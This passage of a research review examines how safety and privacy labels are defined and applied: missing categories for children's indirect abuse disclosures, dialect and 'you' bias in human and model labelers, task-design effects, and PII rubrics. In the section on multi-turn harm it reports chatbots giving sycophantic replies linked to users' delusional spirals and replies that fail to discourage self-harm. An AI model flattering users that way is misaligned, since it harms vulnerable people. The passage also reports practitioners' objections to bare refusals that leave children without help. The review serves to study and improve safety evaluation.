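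### What 174 safety categories describe

In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) searched the category definitions in 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policies for one that covers "passive disclosure of external harm", their term for when a child mentions being hurt at home without asking for help. Child-protection research has found that children often disclose abuse indirectly and a little at a time.

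Each of the 174 definitions was coded by what it describes. Definitions that described the user's own situation were also coded for the source of the harm.

| What the definition describes | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 104 | Llama Guard: responses that encourage violent crimes |
| The user's intent | 25 | Anthropic's usage policy: using the system to develop weapons |
| The user's state, or an effect on the user | 15 | OpenAI: a speaker who expresses an intention to self-harm |
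| Too little to code | 30 | WildGuard: "sexual content", with no published definition |

None of the 15 categories about the user concerns harm that another person inflicts on the user. Ten concern harm from the AI system, such as emotional dependence on it. Two concern the user's disclosure of personal information, and one, OpenAI's self-harm category, concerns harm that users inflict on themselves. The other two don't specify a source of harm.

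KORA, a child-safety benchmark that more than 30 experts helped to develop, defines its category "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability" as content that excuses or normalizes harmful home conditions. A chatbot that does neither can pass, even if it fails to notice that a child is describing abuse.

Some of the coding is debatable. NVIDIA's self-harm category includes expressions of self-harm intent, much like OpenAI's, but Egal and Taskin coded NVIDIA's as output and OpenAI's as user state. Recoding NVIDIA's category would change the totals but not the main finding, because that category doesn't cover harm by someone else either.

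A disclosure can still get a label when the rubric has no category for it. Microsoft's Azure service defines violence as language about physical actions intended to hurt someone, which fits "he hits me when he's drunk". The child's message could then get the same label as a threat, and a filter that blocks violent content would block a report of abuse.

Egal and Taskin also tested six consumer chatbots with five invented conversations. In one, a child who wants help with photosynthesis homework mentions staying outside until one because "mums bf was in a mood again". Five chatbots expressed sympathy and answered the homework question, and the sixth dealt only with the homework. None of the 30 replies asked an open question that lets the child decide what to say next, which is the standard Egal and Taskin took from child-interviewing practice. But all six chatbots recognized the harm when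 the child described a friend's abuse explicitly and asked how to keep their conversations secret. These results fit the audit, but they can't show that the missing category caused the weak replies, because safety categories are only one influence on how a chatbot answers.

People who work with vulnerable children found similar problems. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed invented exchanges to 19 practitioners, including social workers and therapists. In one exchange, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A reply that suggests gifts contains nothing prohibited, but one practitioner called it "totally dismissive" of the age difference. Practitioners also objected to bare refusals, which many benchmarks count as safe, because a child who gets no help may stop looking for it. These judgments are expert opinion about likely effects,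 and nobody measured outcomes for real children.

### What annotators wrote in the comment box

Annotators' comments can show what a labeling scheme fails to record. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, a dataset of prompts designed to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. In the study, 637 annotators rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They also chose reasons such as "stereotype", "sexual" or "violent", and left 5,372 optional comments.

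Many comments described emotions that the form had no option for. Fear came up most often, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent content, but the next largest group was about images that annotators had marked as not harmful. Sadness had 62 mentions, and one annotator called a picture of emaciated people "more sad than harmful".

Annotators also judged the prompt separately from the image, although they had been told to prioritize the image. Some wrote that a prompt was racist but the image was fine. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 annotators chose "violent" as a reason and four chose "not harmful". Annotators explained in comments that the paint looks like blood to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. A label for the image alone can't record that the image's effect depends on the prompt.

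Both men and women also rated harm to others higher, on average, than harm to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, while women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. A single question about whether an image is harmful would leave each annotator to decide whose harm to consider.

Some comments do not show that a harm is missing from the rubric. Annotators called distorted faces disturbing, and 168 comments expressed confusion. A rubric that leaves out distortion is too narrow only if "unsafe" is meant to include images that upset people.

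The counts also don't show how common each concern was, because a third of the annotators left no comments and 90 left more than 20 each. Wang and colleagues used a language model to detect moral reasoning in the comments and found it in about a quarter of them. That figure is rough, since the model's F1 on a separate test set ranged from 0.24 to 0.54 across six kinds of moral concern. Wang and colleagues present comments as a supplement to policy-based labels, not a replacement.

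### Implicit and coded abuse

Saying that a group was bred for sports and entertainment but little else is demeaning, even without swear words. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) counts text as implicit if it contains no profanity, slurs or swearwords. By this measure, only 30 percent of the Davidson dataset and 26 percent of a dataset of 80,000 tweets were implicit. The measure also counts harmless text, so it is only indirect evidence that these datasets contain little coded abuse.

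Labeled datasets miss some harms partly because of how researchers find examples. Many search social media for keywords. A search for slurs misses messages that imply contempt without using them, so annotators never get to label those messages, even if the rubric covers implied contempt.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to generate about 274,000 statements, half toxic and half benign, and 98 percent of them contained no crude words. Training existing classifiers further on these statements improved their performance by 7 to 19 percent on three datasets of implicit abuse written by people. Much of the classifiers' weakness on implicit abuse therefore came from their training examples.

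Some recent rubrics explicitly cover coded abuse. The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes coded language, dog whistles and seemingly neutral statements that serve to marginalize a group. Annotators still need enough context to recognize them. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed annotators Reddit comments in their threads and asked what each comment implied. Their scheme records what a comment says about its subject separately from the attitudes of the commenter, the public and experts toward that claim. It can therefore handle a boast such as "white people invented civilization", which insults nobody directly and counts as toxic partly because an expert would reject it.

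Even this dataset has a filter that could remove subtle cases. GPT-4o flagged roughly 10 percent of threads as toxic, and annotators saw only threads from that group. Schouten and colleagues expected the filter to keep most implicit abuse because language models tend to label too much text as toxic. Any abuse in the remaining threads is unlabeled.

The problem is worse in languages with few datasets. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found no resource with a self-harm label for Hausa, a major West African language. For Swahili, the coverage came from material translated or adapted from English, which doesn't represent the euphemisms Swahili speakers use for self-harm.

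### Harm that builds over several turns

Some conversations harm people even though few of their messages would break a rule. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). A flattering reply fits none of Llama Guard's categories, even though thousands of such replies may help convince someone of a delusion.

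The logs can't show how much the flattery contributed to the harm, because everyone in the study had reported harm and there was no comparison with people who received similar flattery and weren't harmed. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that declared romantic interest, but the researchers note that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of such conversations to other chatbots and used a language model to judge each new reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the replies failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of cases, and in 41.1 percent when the chatbot also received 350 earlier messages. This is strong evidence that short tests can understate risk, but weaker evidence for labeling whole conversations. A reply that fails to discourage self-harm is faulty on its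 own, so a label on that reply would record the fault if the test was long enough to produce it.

Labels can account for more context in stages. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) judges each reply against the message before it, since the same words may support someone after a bad day and harm someone in a crisis. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026), on harmless images that become harmful in combination, had annotators inspect each image separately and then judge the whole sequence. The same procedure could work for conversations.

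Annotators need enough context to recognize a harm, even when the rubric names it. *Opir* (2026), which describes a family of safety classifiers, lists "sustained abuse" and "coercive control" among its categories. An annotator who sees only one message could at most guess that either was taking place.

### Severity lost in yes-or-no labels

A yes-or-no label gives a mildly insulting reply the same weight as detailed encouragement of suicide. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had annotators grade 1,250 prompts and chatbot replies as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The annotators graded 95 replies low, 39 medium and 7 high, and binary labels would have recorded all 141 as harmful.

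Suppose a new version of the chatbot produced 60 low, 39 medium and 20 high-severity replies to the same prompts. The number of harmful replies would fall from 141 to 119, and a binary evaluation would count this as an improvement, even though the number of high-severity replies had nearly tripled. Binary labels also miss the reduction in severity when a chatbot answers a high-severity prompt with a low-severity reply, because both count as harmful.

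Developers collapse scales because graded labels are harder to apply consistently. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators who disagreed on a four-point scale of harm usually differed by one step, which the paper cites to support training on two categories. Merging the categories removes some disagreements, but two annotators who differ by one step across the middle of the scale still give opposite labels, and the binary labels no longer record severity.

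A scale can also measure something other than harm. The five-point version of the policy in *Jagged Judges* mentions implicit stereotyping at level 3, "moderately toxic", and places explicit hate speech and slurs higher, so it ranks messages partly by how openly they express contempt. But a veiled threat from someone who knows the victim's address may be more dangerous than a stranger's slur.

### When a narrow rubric is a sound choice

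Developers have good reasons to leave some harms out. Annotators can decide more easily whether a message contains a threat than whether a relationship is coercive. Taking context into account also requires more labor and expertise. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that their open-ended method is labor-intensive and that labeling by conventional categories keeps annotation relatively simple. Kempermann and colleagues note that human ratings of advice for particular users would require experts, such as clinicians, and extensive training.

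Broader rubrics can also flag too much. Cha and colleagues criticize a benchmark that treats a question about drinking too much alcohol at a party as inappropriate, because a young person may have good reason to ask it.

A detector for passive disclosure would be especially prone to false alarms because ordinary complaints about parents are common. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations with children contain a real disclosure of abuse, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would produce 90 correct flags and 1,998 false ones, so about 4 percent of its flags would be correct.

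Egal and Taskin give this as one reason for not proposing a detector. They add that existing classifiers only block, filter or refuse, that a warning to a parent may reach the abuser, and that inspecting children's messages conflicts with their privacy. These are strong objections to automatic monitoring, but they don't apply to a test set of invented disclosures, which researchers could use to score chatbots' replies without reading any child's messages. Egal and Taskin ask for this kind of evaluation category.

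A narrow rubric is defensible when it suits the task and the label's name is equally narrow. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the narrow label as evidence about the broad harm. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and 60 of them contain an explicit violation in a single message. If a classifier finds 57 of the 60, the developer can correctly claim 95 percent recall for explicit violations. If it finds none of the other 40 conversations, its recall for harmful conversations is 57 percent, but the developer cannot discover this from the labels.

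If a developer labels single replies for encouragement of self-harm and has evidence that annotators apply the rubric correctly, the developer can claim that a positive label identifies such encouragement in the languages and kinds of conversation tested. A negative label supports the claim that the reply contains no encouragement of the kind the rubric describes, but not that the user is safe or that the conversation did no harm. If the labels are binary, the developer can report how many replies met the rubric's definition but not how serious they were.

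## Irrelevant influences on harm labels

Even when a rubric describes a harm fully, annotators and labeling models can respond to something other than the harm, such as a swear word, a dialect or the order of the questions. Messick described this as construct-irrelevant variance.

### Why more annotators don't help

Suppose each annotator has a 20 percent chance of wrongly calling a harmless comment hateful, independently of the others. A majority of three will be wrong about 10 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 1 percent. Now suppose the comment contains a swear word, and 60 percent of annotators mistake it for hate speech. A majority of three will call it hateful about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75 percent. Adding annotators then makes the wrong label more likely, because most of them share the reaction that causes it.

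An annotator's reaction to a comment may come from the text, the task or the annotator's own background and beliefs. Unlike random mistakes, which affect all comments alike, systematic mistakes affect particular speakers, topics or kinds of conversation, so they can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

### Dialect, names and identity terms

The best-known example concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in this dialect. In the Davidson dataset, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and a slightly negative correlation with "hate speech".

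The correlation doesn't prove that annotators misread the dialect, because the dataset's creators found tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech vocabulary, which may have collected more swearing in one dialect than in another. In an experiment that gives better evidence, Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5 percent of the answers were "yes". The figure fell to 33.1 percent when the researchers named the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the added information changed the labels. It is less clear which labels were right, because some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

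*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether dialect affects labels when the content stays the same. Törnberg wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English and had 19 models label each version. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by an average of 15 points. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and Törnberg created the African American English versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not match how speakers write.

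Names had much weaker effects. When a biography had a name associated with Black people instead of white people, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to call the person aggressive, but the average gap was only 1.2 points. The models even favored Black names when judging whether to hire someone. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained the models against the kind of bias that is easiest to audit. A developer who tests a labeling model only by swapping names could therefore miss its response to dialect.

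Classifiers show a similar pattern. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as text in standard American English. The effect on users depends on the threshold for removing posts. If two harmless posts score 0.36 and 0.20, a threshold of 0.3 removes only the first, while a threshold of 0.5 removes neither.

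A classifier can learn to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity even if every label is correct. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often appear in abusive posts, so a dataset may contain many hateful examples with these words and few harmless ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) traces this finding to a 2018 study by Dixon and colleagues. The word "white" may have become such a sign for some of the classifiers that Khurana and colleagues tested.

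### Profanity and slurs

HateCheck, the set of test sentences that Khurana and colleagues also used, includes pairs of sentences in which the same word is hateful in one and harmless in the other. For example, a swear word expresses hostility to women in one sentence and enthusiasm for an idea in another. Other pairs contain reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with affection or pride.

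HateCheck tested four classifiers in 2021. They handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but got only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless reclaimed slurs right. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Harmless swearing is common, so a classifier can learn that a swear word doesn't always signal hate, but it sees few slurs used in friendship. This is plausible, but the test can't show whether the classifiers saw too few such examples or saw mislabeled ones.

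Friendly insults cause similar errors. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many accounts of prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, and the service scored these as if they were sincere.

### Missing context

An unknown adult who tells a 13-year-old "don't tell your mum about our chats" may be grooming the child, but an older sibling may send the same words about a surprise present. Sabadin and colleagues use this pair to show that the text alone can't determine the label. Annotators who don't know who sent the message have to guess, and they may base their guesses on its tone or vocabulary.

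Seeing a message in context can change how raters label it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares two sets of labels for about 9,900 replies on news sites. The original raters, who saw each reply alone, called 7.2 percent of the replies toxic. Later raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called 1.2 percent toxic, though some of the difference may come from using different raters. Context can also make a label more severe, as when "Do it tonight" follows a conversation about suicide.

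### The language of the text

Labels can also change when the same content appears in another language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied the safety of chatbots' replies to the same dangerous requests in ten languages. Their statistical model separates four influences on whether a reply is safe:

- how safe the chatbot is in general
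- how difficult the request is in English
- how difficult the language is overall
- how much harder or easier one request becomes in one language

Psychologists call the last of these differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability have different chances of answering a test question correctly depending on which group they belong to.

Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in this last influence, but native speakers found severe mistranslations among the most extreme cases. Such errors can make labels wrong because developers often translate English examples and copy their labels. If a translation garbles a request for a weapon, the copied label "harmful" describes the English original, not the translation. Of the 61 chatbot configurations tested in the study, 22 had their highest failure rate in English, so models are not always less safe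 in other languages.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, from a keyword list to recent safety models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system scored harmful examples above harmless look-alikes, and compared the results with individual native speakers' accuracy on the same examples. The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

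These failures can look like fairness if an evaluation reports only false positives. A system that can barely process a language may flag almost nothing in it, so it rarely silences harmless speakers but also fails to protect them.

### Order, layout and prompts

Task design can change labels even when the text and definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of one task. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and each tweet got three annotations per version.

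| Version of the task | Offensive (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0 | 31.8 |

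The single screen produced the fewest positive labels for both hate speech and offensive language. It also required the fewest clicks, and survey research shows that people often settle for a good-enough answer to save effort. Fatigue may explain why annotators labeled fewer tweets as offensive when they had to check all the tweets for hate speech first.

Task design also affects the labels that models assign. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under twelve versions of the task, running each version three times. They varied the order of the questions, whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same version but 0.76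 between versions.

Presenting six tweets at a time lowered the share labeled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. It raised the share labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for all of them. Asking for confidence raised the share labeled offensive by 2.3 points.

These differences make an estimate much less certain. The estimated share of offensive tweets has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way if only chance in the selection of tweets is counted, and 12.8 points if the choice of version and model is also counted. The shares varied more across the versions of the task given to models than across the five given to people, but this comparison is rough because the two experiments changed different features of the task.

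Kern and colleagues offer two ways to understand the effects of the labeling screen's design on labels. If each tweet has a true label, the effects are errors. If all versions of the screen are equally legitimate, changing the screen changes the concept being measured.

### How labeling models misread "you"

Researchers have long used Perspective to study online conversations, and many will need a replacement when it shuts down. Yue and Vance tested whether labels from models would lead to the same conclusions as labels from humans. Their main dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites, each usually rated by four crowd raters. They used 1.25 million comments in about 271,000 threads and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, which made 7.6 percent of the comments toxic.

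They compared these labels with those of seven labeling models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and seven conventional classifiers. The models received the same question and definitions as the raters. Haiku labeled every comment, while Sonnet and most of the others labeled a sample of about 60,000.

The models treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that humans had labeled non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a second-person word and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent, respectively. Haiku's higher overall flagging rate doesn't explain the pattern. When Yue and Vance made each model flag only as many comments as humans had labeled toxic, all seven models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

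Comments were then edited to test whether the word "you" itself caused the flags. Changing "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4 to 19.5 percent. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies raised it from 9.8 to 14.6 percent. Haiku flagged a sentence recommending an "awesome article" to "you" but not the same sentence with "they".

Some of these flags may be correct. No rater called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though it is plainly an insult. Changing "you" to "they" also changes whom a comment insults, and no human relabeled the edited comments. But missed insults are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Even among comments that no rater had marked for toxicity or any related problem, Haiku flagged 8.3 percent of those without a second-person word and 42.9 percent of those with four or more.

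The error matters because people write "you" more often in replies. Among non-toxic comments, 23 percent of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61 percent of those six or more replies down. A model that overreacts to "you" therefore makes conversations seem to grow more toxic as they go on. At any depth in a thread:

Share flagged = (share truly toxic × share of toxic comments flagged) + (share truly non-toxic × share of non-toxic comments flagged)

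In an example from the study, 10 percent of comments are toxic at every depth of a thread, and the model catches 80 percent of them at every depth. It wrongly flags 5 percent of non-toxic comments at the start of the thread, and one percentage point more at each level below. The flagged share therefore rises from 12.5 percent at the start to 17.9 percent six levels down, although the true share stays at 10 percent. If the model wrongly flagged 5 percent at every level, the flagged share would stay at 12.5 percent.

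On the real comments, Haiku changed the answers to several common questions.

| Measure | Human labels | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Change in toxic share per level of reply | −0.12 points | +0.93 points |
| Change in a thread's toxic share when its length doubles | +0.15 points | +1.93 points |
| Risk that a reply is toxic if the comment it answers is toxic, relative to other replies | 2.39 times | 1.80 times |

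The first result is the strongest evidence that "you" changed a conclusion. The rise disappeared when Yue and Vance compared comments with the same number of second-person words, and rewriting the word removed about two thirds of the distortion. There was also no rise when raters could see the comment being answered. The third result has a different explanation, because Haiku flags so many comments that its figure would be low even if it followed the raters' votes. The human figure also falls, to 1.63, when only one rater labels each comment.

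The size of the error depends on the model and its threshold. When Haiku rated toxicity from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the human labels did, about a third of the distortion by depth remained. Under the same limit, Gemma, an open model, showed no clear distortion. Detoxify, a classifier used as a stand-in for Perspective, did not produce a false rise.

Three obvious remedies increased Haiku's distortion: telling it that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, showing it the comment being answered, and giving it eight labeled examples. The examples also slightly improved its agreement with the human labels, so a developer who chose the prompt with the best agreement would have chosen a worse one for studying conversations.

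Haiku also flagged "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. Outside the news comments, its other errors were often larger than this one, so the false rise does not generalize to all conversations.

### When the test set shares the error

Training and test examples usually come from the same labeled dataset, so if annotators misread a dialect, the same mistake appears in both, and a classifier that learns it can outscore one that doesn't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test posts are offensive, but annotators also label 200 harmless posts as offensive because of their dialect. A classifier that learned the annotators' mistake in training could score an F1 of 1.0. A classifier that flags only the 100 offensive posts would have a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, for an F1 of 0.5.

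Sap and colleagues found a warning sign of this problem in a classifier trained on the Davidson dataset. Its accuracy was 94.3 percent on test tweets in African American English and 87.5 percent on those in English associated with white users. But among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, it classified 46.3 percent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of the others. Accuracy could remain high because most of the dataset's tweets are labeled offensive, so these errors affected few tweets.

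On Civil Comments, the two classifiers that agreed best with the human labels had a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for a single rater. Both had been trained partly on labels from the same raters. They may be good at recognizing toxicity or at reproducing those raters' habits, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Classifiers don't learn every irrelevant influence equally well. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from each version of their task and found that they did not score higher when tested on labels from the same version than on labels from the others. One likely reason is that a tweet's text includes dialect and swear words, which a classifier can learn from, but nothing about the screen on which an annotator saw it.

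### When an influence belongs to the concept

Messick held that whether an influence is irrelevant depends on how strong the evidence and arguments are for treating it as part of the construct. He also allowed that it can depend on the purpose of the test. Reading skill contaminates a test of subject knowledge, but it is relevant if the test only has to predict success in a job that requires reading. Similarly, swearing may be relevant to a label that only has to predict which comments users will report.

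Suppose a gay man greets a gay friend with a reclaimed slur.

| What the label covers | Does the greeting count? | Role of the slur | Role of the speaker's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of a slur | Yes | Decides the label | Irrelevant |
| An intention to demean a group | No | Weak evidence | Evidence of what he meant |
| Language likely to drive readers away | Depends on the readers | Matters if it upsets them | Matters if they know it |
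| Language unsuitable for young children | Yes | Decides the label | Irrelevant |

An annotator who reacts to the slur is right under the first and last definitions but may be wrong under the second. Members of the targeted group may also disagree about the right label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label posts containing slurs their own communities had reclaimed. Agreement was low in every group. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' judgments better when the annotators assumed that the post's author was an outsider. The sample was small and came from networks of people interested in AI, so it can't show what each community as a whole thinks.

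Experts also include some features of style in the concept of hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) identifies eight aspects of hate speech, based on published definitions, interviews and a sorting exercise with ten researchers. These include the speaker, the context and the style of language, which covers word choice, sentence structure and whether the words are reported speech. This supports treating a quoted slur differently from a direct attack, but it doesn't justify a penalty for dialect. To defend such a penalty, a developer would have to explain why a grammatical feature of African American English makes a message more hateful.

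The word "you" can be relevant too, because it can help identify the target of a personal attack, but it is not evidence that an attack took place. Even when Yue and Vance asked Haiku specifically about personal attacks on Wikipedia talk pages, it flagged harmless comments with a second-person word 7.8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without one.

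## Labels for personal identifiers

A labeler marking PII has to decide where each identifier starts and ends, what type it is, and whether it counts as private. Two people can agree that a message contains a phone number and still disagree about whether the country code is part of it, or whether a plumber's business number needs protection.

### How labelers mark spans

*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that labeled more than 40,000 texts from 13 language regions. At least two annotators marked the identifiers in each text and classified each by type, such as passport number or license plate. The project accepted their work if their agreement was at least 85 percent. Otherwise, an expert could pick the better version and correct it, although experts reviewed only 10 to 15 percent of the data in the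 main phase.

Annotators often confused identifier types that look alike, such as credit card and bank account numbers, or social security and health insurance numbers. These mistakes matter to a company that blocks one type and allows the other, but much less to the person whose number it is, because a filter that masks every identifier would hide the number under either label.

Training greatly improved the labels. In European Portuguese, annotators' recall against the experts' answers rose from 2 percent in the pilot to 97 percent in the main phase. People can evidently learn a long, detailed list of identifier types. But the improvement does not show that the list captures privacy, because the experts applied the same list.

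Expert annotation is expensive, as *Meddies-PII* (2026) notes, and privacy rules make real personal data hard to share. Many developers therefore insert fake identifiers into text, as OpenAI did for part of Privacy Filter's training data. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests how well detectors work on unfamiliar writing, does this with handwritten templates. The resulting labels contain no mistakes from inattention, but they record what kind of identifier the generator inserted, even if no reader could tell from the sentence. They also omit identifying details that the template's writer didn't plan as identifiers.

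### Whose number it is, and how much of it appears

Whether a particular name or number is private depends on more than its type, so OpenAI built a condition into most of the eight definitions it uses for Privacy Filter.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Person | The name of a private person, or a username that identifies someone |
| Address | A specific location associated with a private person |
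| Email | An address for personal communication, or one that identifies a private person |
| Phone | A number associated with a private person |
| Web link | A link or IP address that identifies a private person or is meant for a private audience |
| Date | A date of birth or other date that identifies a private person |
| Account number | A credit card, bank account or other account identifier |
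| Secret | A password, access key or other credential |

The definitions of account numbers and secrets have no such condition, so a company's bank account counts just as an employee's does. *ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026) treats the two differently. In one of its synthetic Korean documents, it labels an employee's payroll account "mask" and the account that receives customers' insurance premiums "keep". Both accounts are the same type and are linked to the same company, so the labeler can tell them apart only by reading what each is for.

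Public figures raise a similar problem. OpenAI wants Privacy Filter to preserve public information, and it has trained an internal version that separates private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. But a labeler may need to know who someone is to decide whether a name is public, and the text may not include that information.

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, chose the opposite policy for business contacts. Their detector, built at Cisco, flags every identifier whose type is clear from the context, including a company's phone number, and leaves other software to decide which are sensitive. Their rubric also covers partial numbers, so the labeler marks the four digits in "My credit card number ends in 4327". Privacy Filter's eight short definitions don't mention partial numbers.

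The two rubrics also treat fake values differently. OpenAI excludes placeholders, such as a sample access key in a programming manual. Hsu and Berlin label any number that the text presents as a credit card number, even one that fails the arithmetic check built into real card numbers. They would label "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" positive, although few readers would think it was a real card number. This rule makes sense for a scanner that passes candidates to a later check, but it would be a poor rule for counting the people a leaked file exposes.

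In some rubrics, including those of *CAPID* (2026) and *PII-Bench* (Shen, 2026), an identifier's label depends on whether it is relevant to the question a user asks a chatbot. A recipient's address has to stay in a request for help with a mailing label, but it is unnecessary in a question about grammar. Shen found that current models detect PII adequately but are much worse at judging which PII the question requires.

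### How the law defines personal information

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In *Is Your Model Sensitive?*, Gambarelli, Gangemi and Tripodi (2022) quote this definition and build a dataset around it. Its 61 categories include topics such as health as well as names and numbers. They label sentences instead of spans, because a sentence can reveal an illness without containing an identifier.

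PII often has a narrower meaning than "personal data" has under the GDPR. *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (2025) uses "PII" for information that identifies someone on its own, such as an email address. A person's age isn't PII in this sense, but it is personal data under the GDPR if other details make clear whose age it is. The GDPR's definition also covers information about public figures and a named employee's work number, but not a company's general switchboard number.

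*Simple Yet Effective* (2025) draws on the GDPR and several other privacy laws to list 7 categories and 36 subcategories of personal information. Labelers can follow this list much more easily than the legal text. But a list of types can't reproduce the GDPR's definition of personal data, however long it is, because the definition depends on whether information relates to an identifiable person, and the same type of information can meet it in one case and not in another.

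The US health privacy rules known as HIPAA list 18 kinds of identifier. A hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes all of them and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The list includes names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and all dates about the patient except the year. It ends with any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

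This list is broader than the two rubrics in several ways. It includes a patient's admission date even if the date alone identifies nobody, whereas Privacy Filter's definition covers only dates that identify a private person. It also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Hsu and Berlin's 12 categories include patient ID numbers but not names, postal addresses or dates, so a detector could score perfectly against their labels and still leave a patient's name in the record. They don't present their detector as a way to comply with HIPAA, but a buyer who sees only a high score for "PII detection" might use it that way.

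### Relabeling two benchmarks

Hsu and Berlin wanted to combine 77 public datasets, many of which followed different labeling rules, so they relabeled every example instead of only matching up the category names. For each of their 12 categories, they wrote a "constitution" that defines what belongs in the category, how much evidence the text must contain, where the labeled span begins and ends, and how to handle common edge cases. GPT-5 Mini then labeled each text using the relevant constitutions and gave reasons for its labels.

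They applied the same method to two benchmarks, which lets them compare old and new labels on the same text. One is a dataset of 500,000 examples from AI4Privacy, which also published the PII-Masking-300k benchmark that OpenAI used. The other is Nemotron-PII, a fully synthetic dataset from NVIDIA described in *Nemotron PII* (Steier, Manoel and colleagues, 2025).

On AI4Privacy, the new labels mostly removed positives. The largest changes were for credit cards, driver's licenses, passports, social security numbers and tax numbers. In these five categories, 59 to 86 percent of the texts labeled positive in at least one label set were positive only under the original labels.

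One of the removed positives is "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which AI4Privacy labels as containing a passport number. The sentence doesn't mention a passport, and the code could equally belong to a ticket or a membership card. Since the dataset is synthetic, the original label may well be correct about what the generator inserted, but a reader can't determine that from the sentence.

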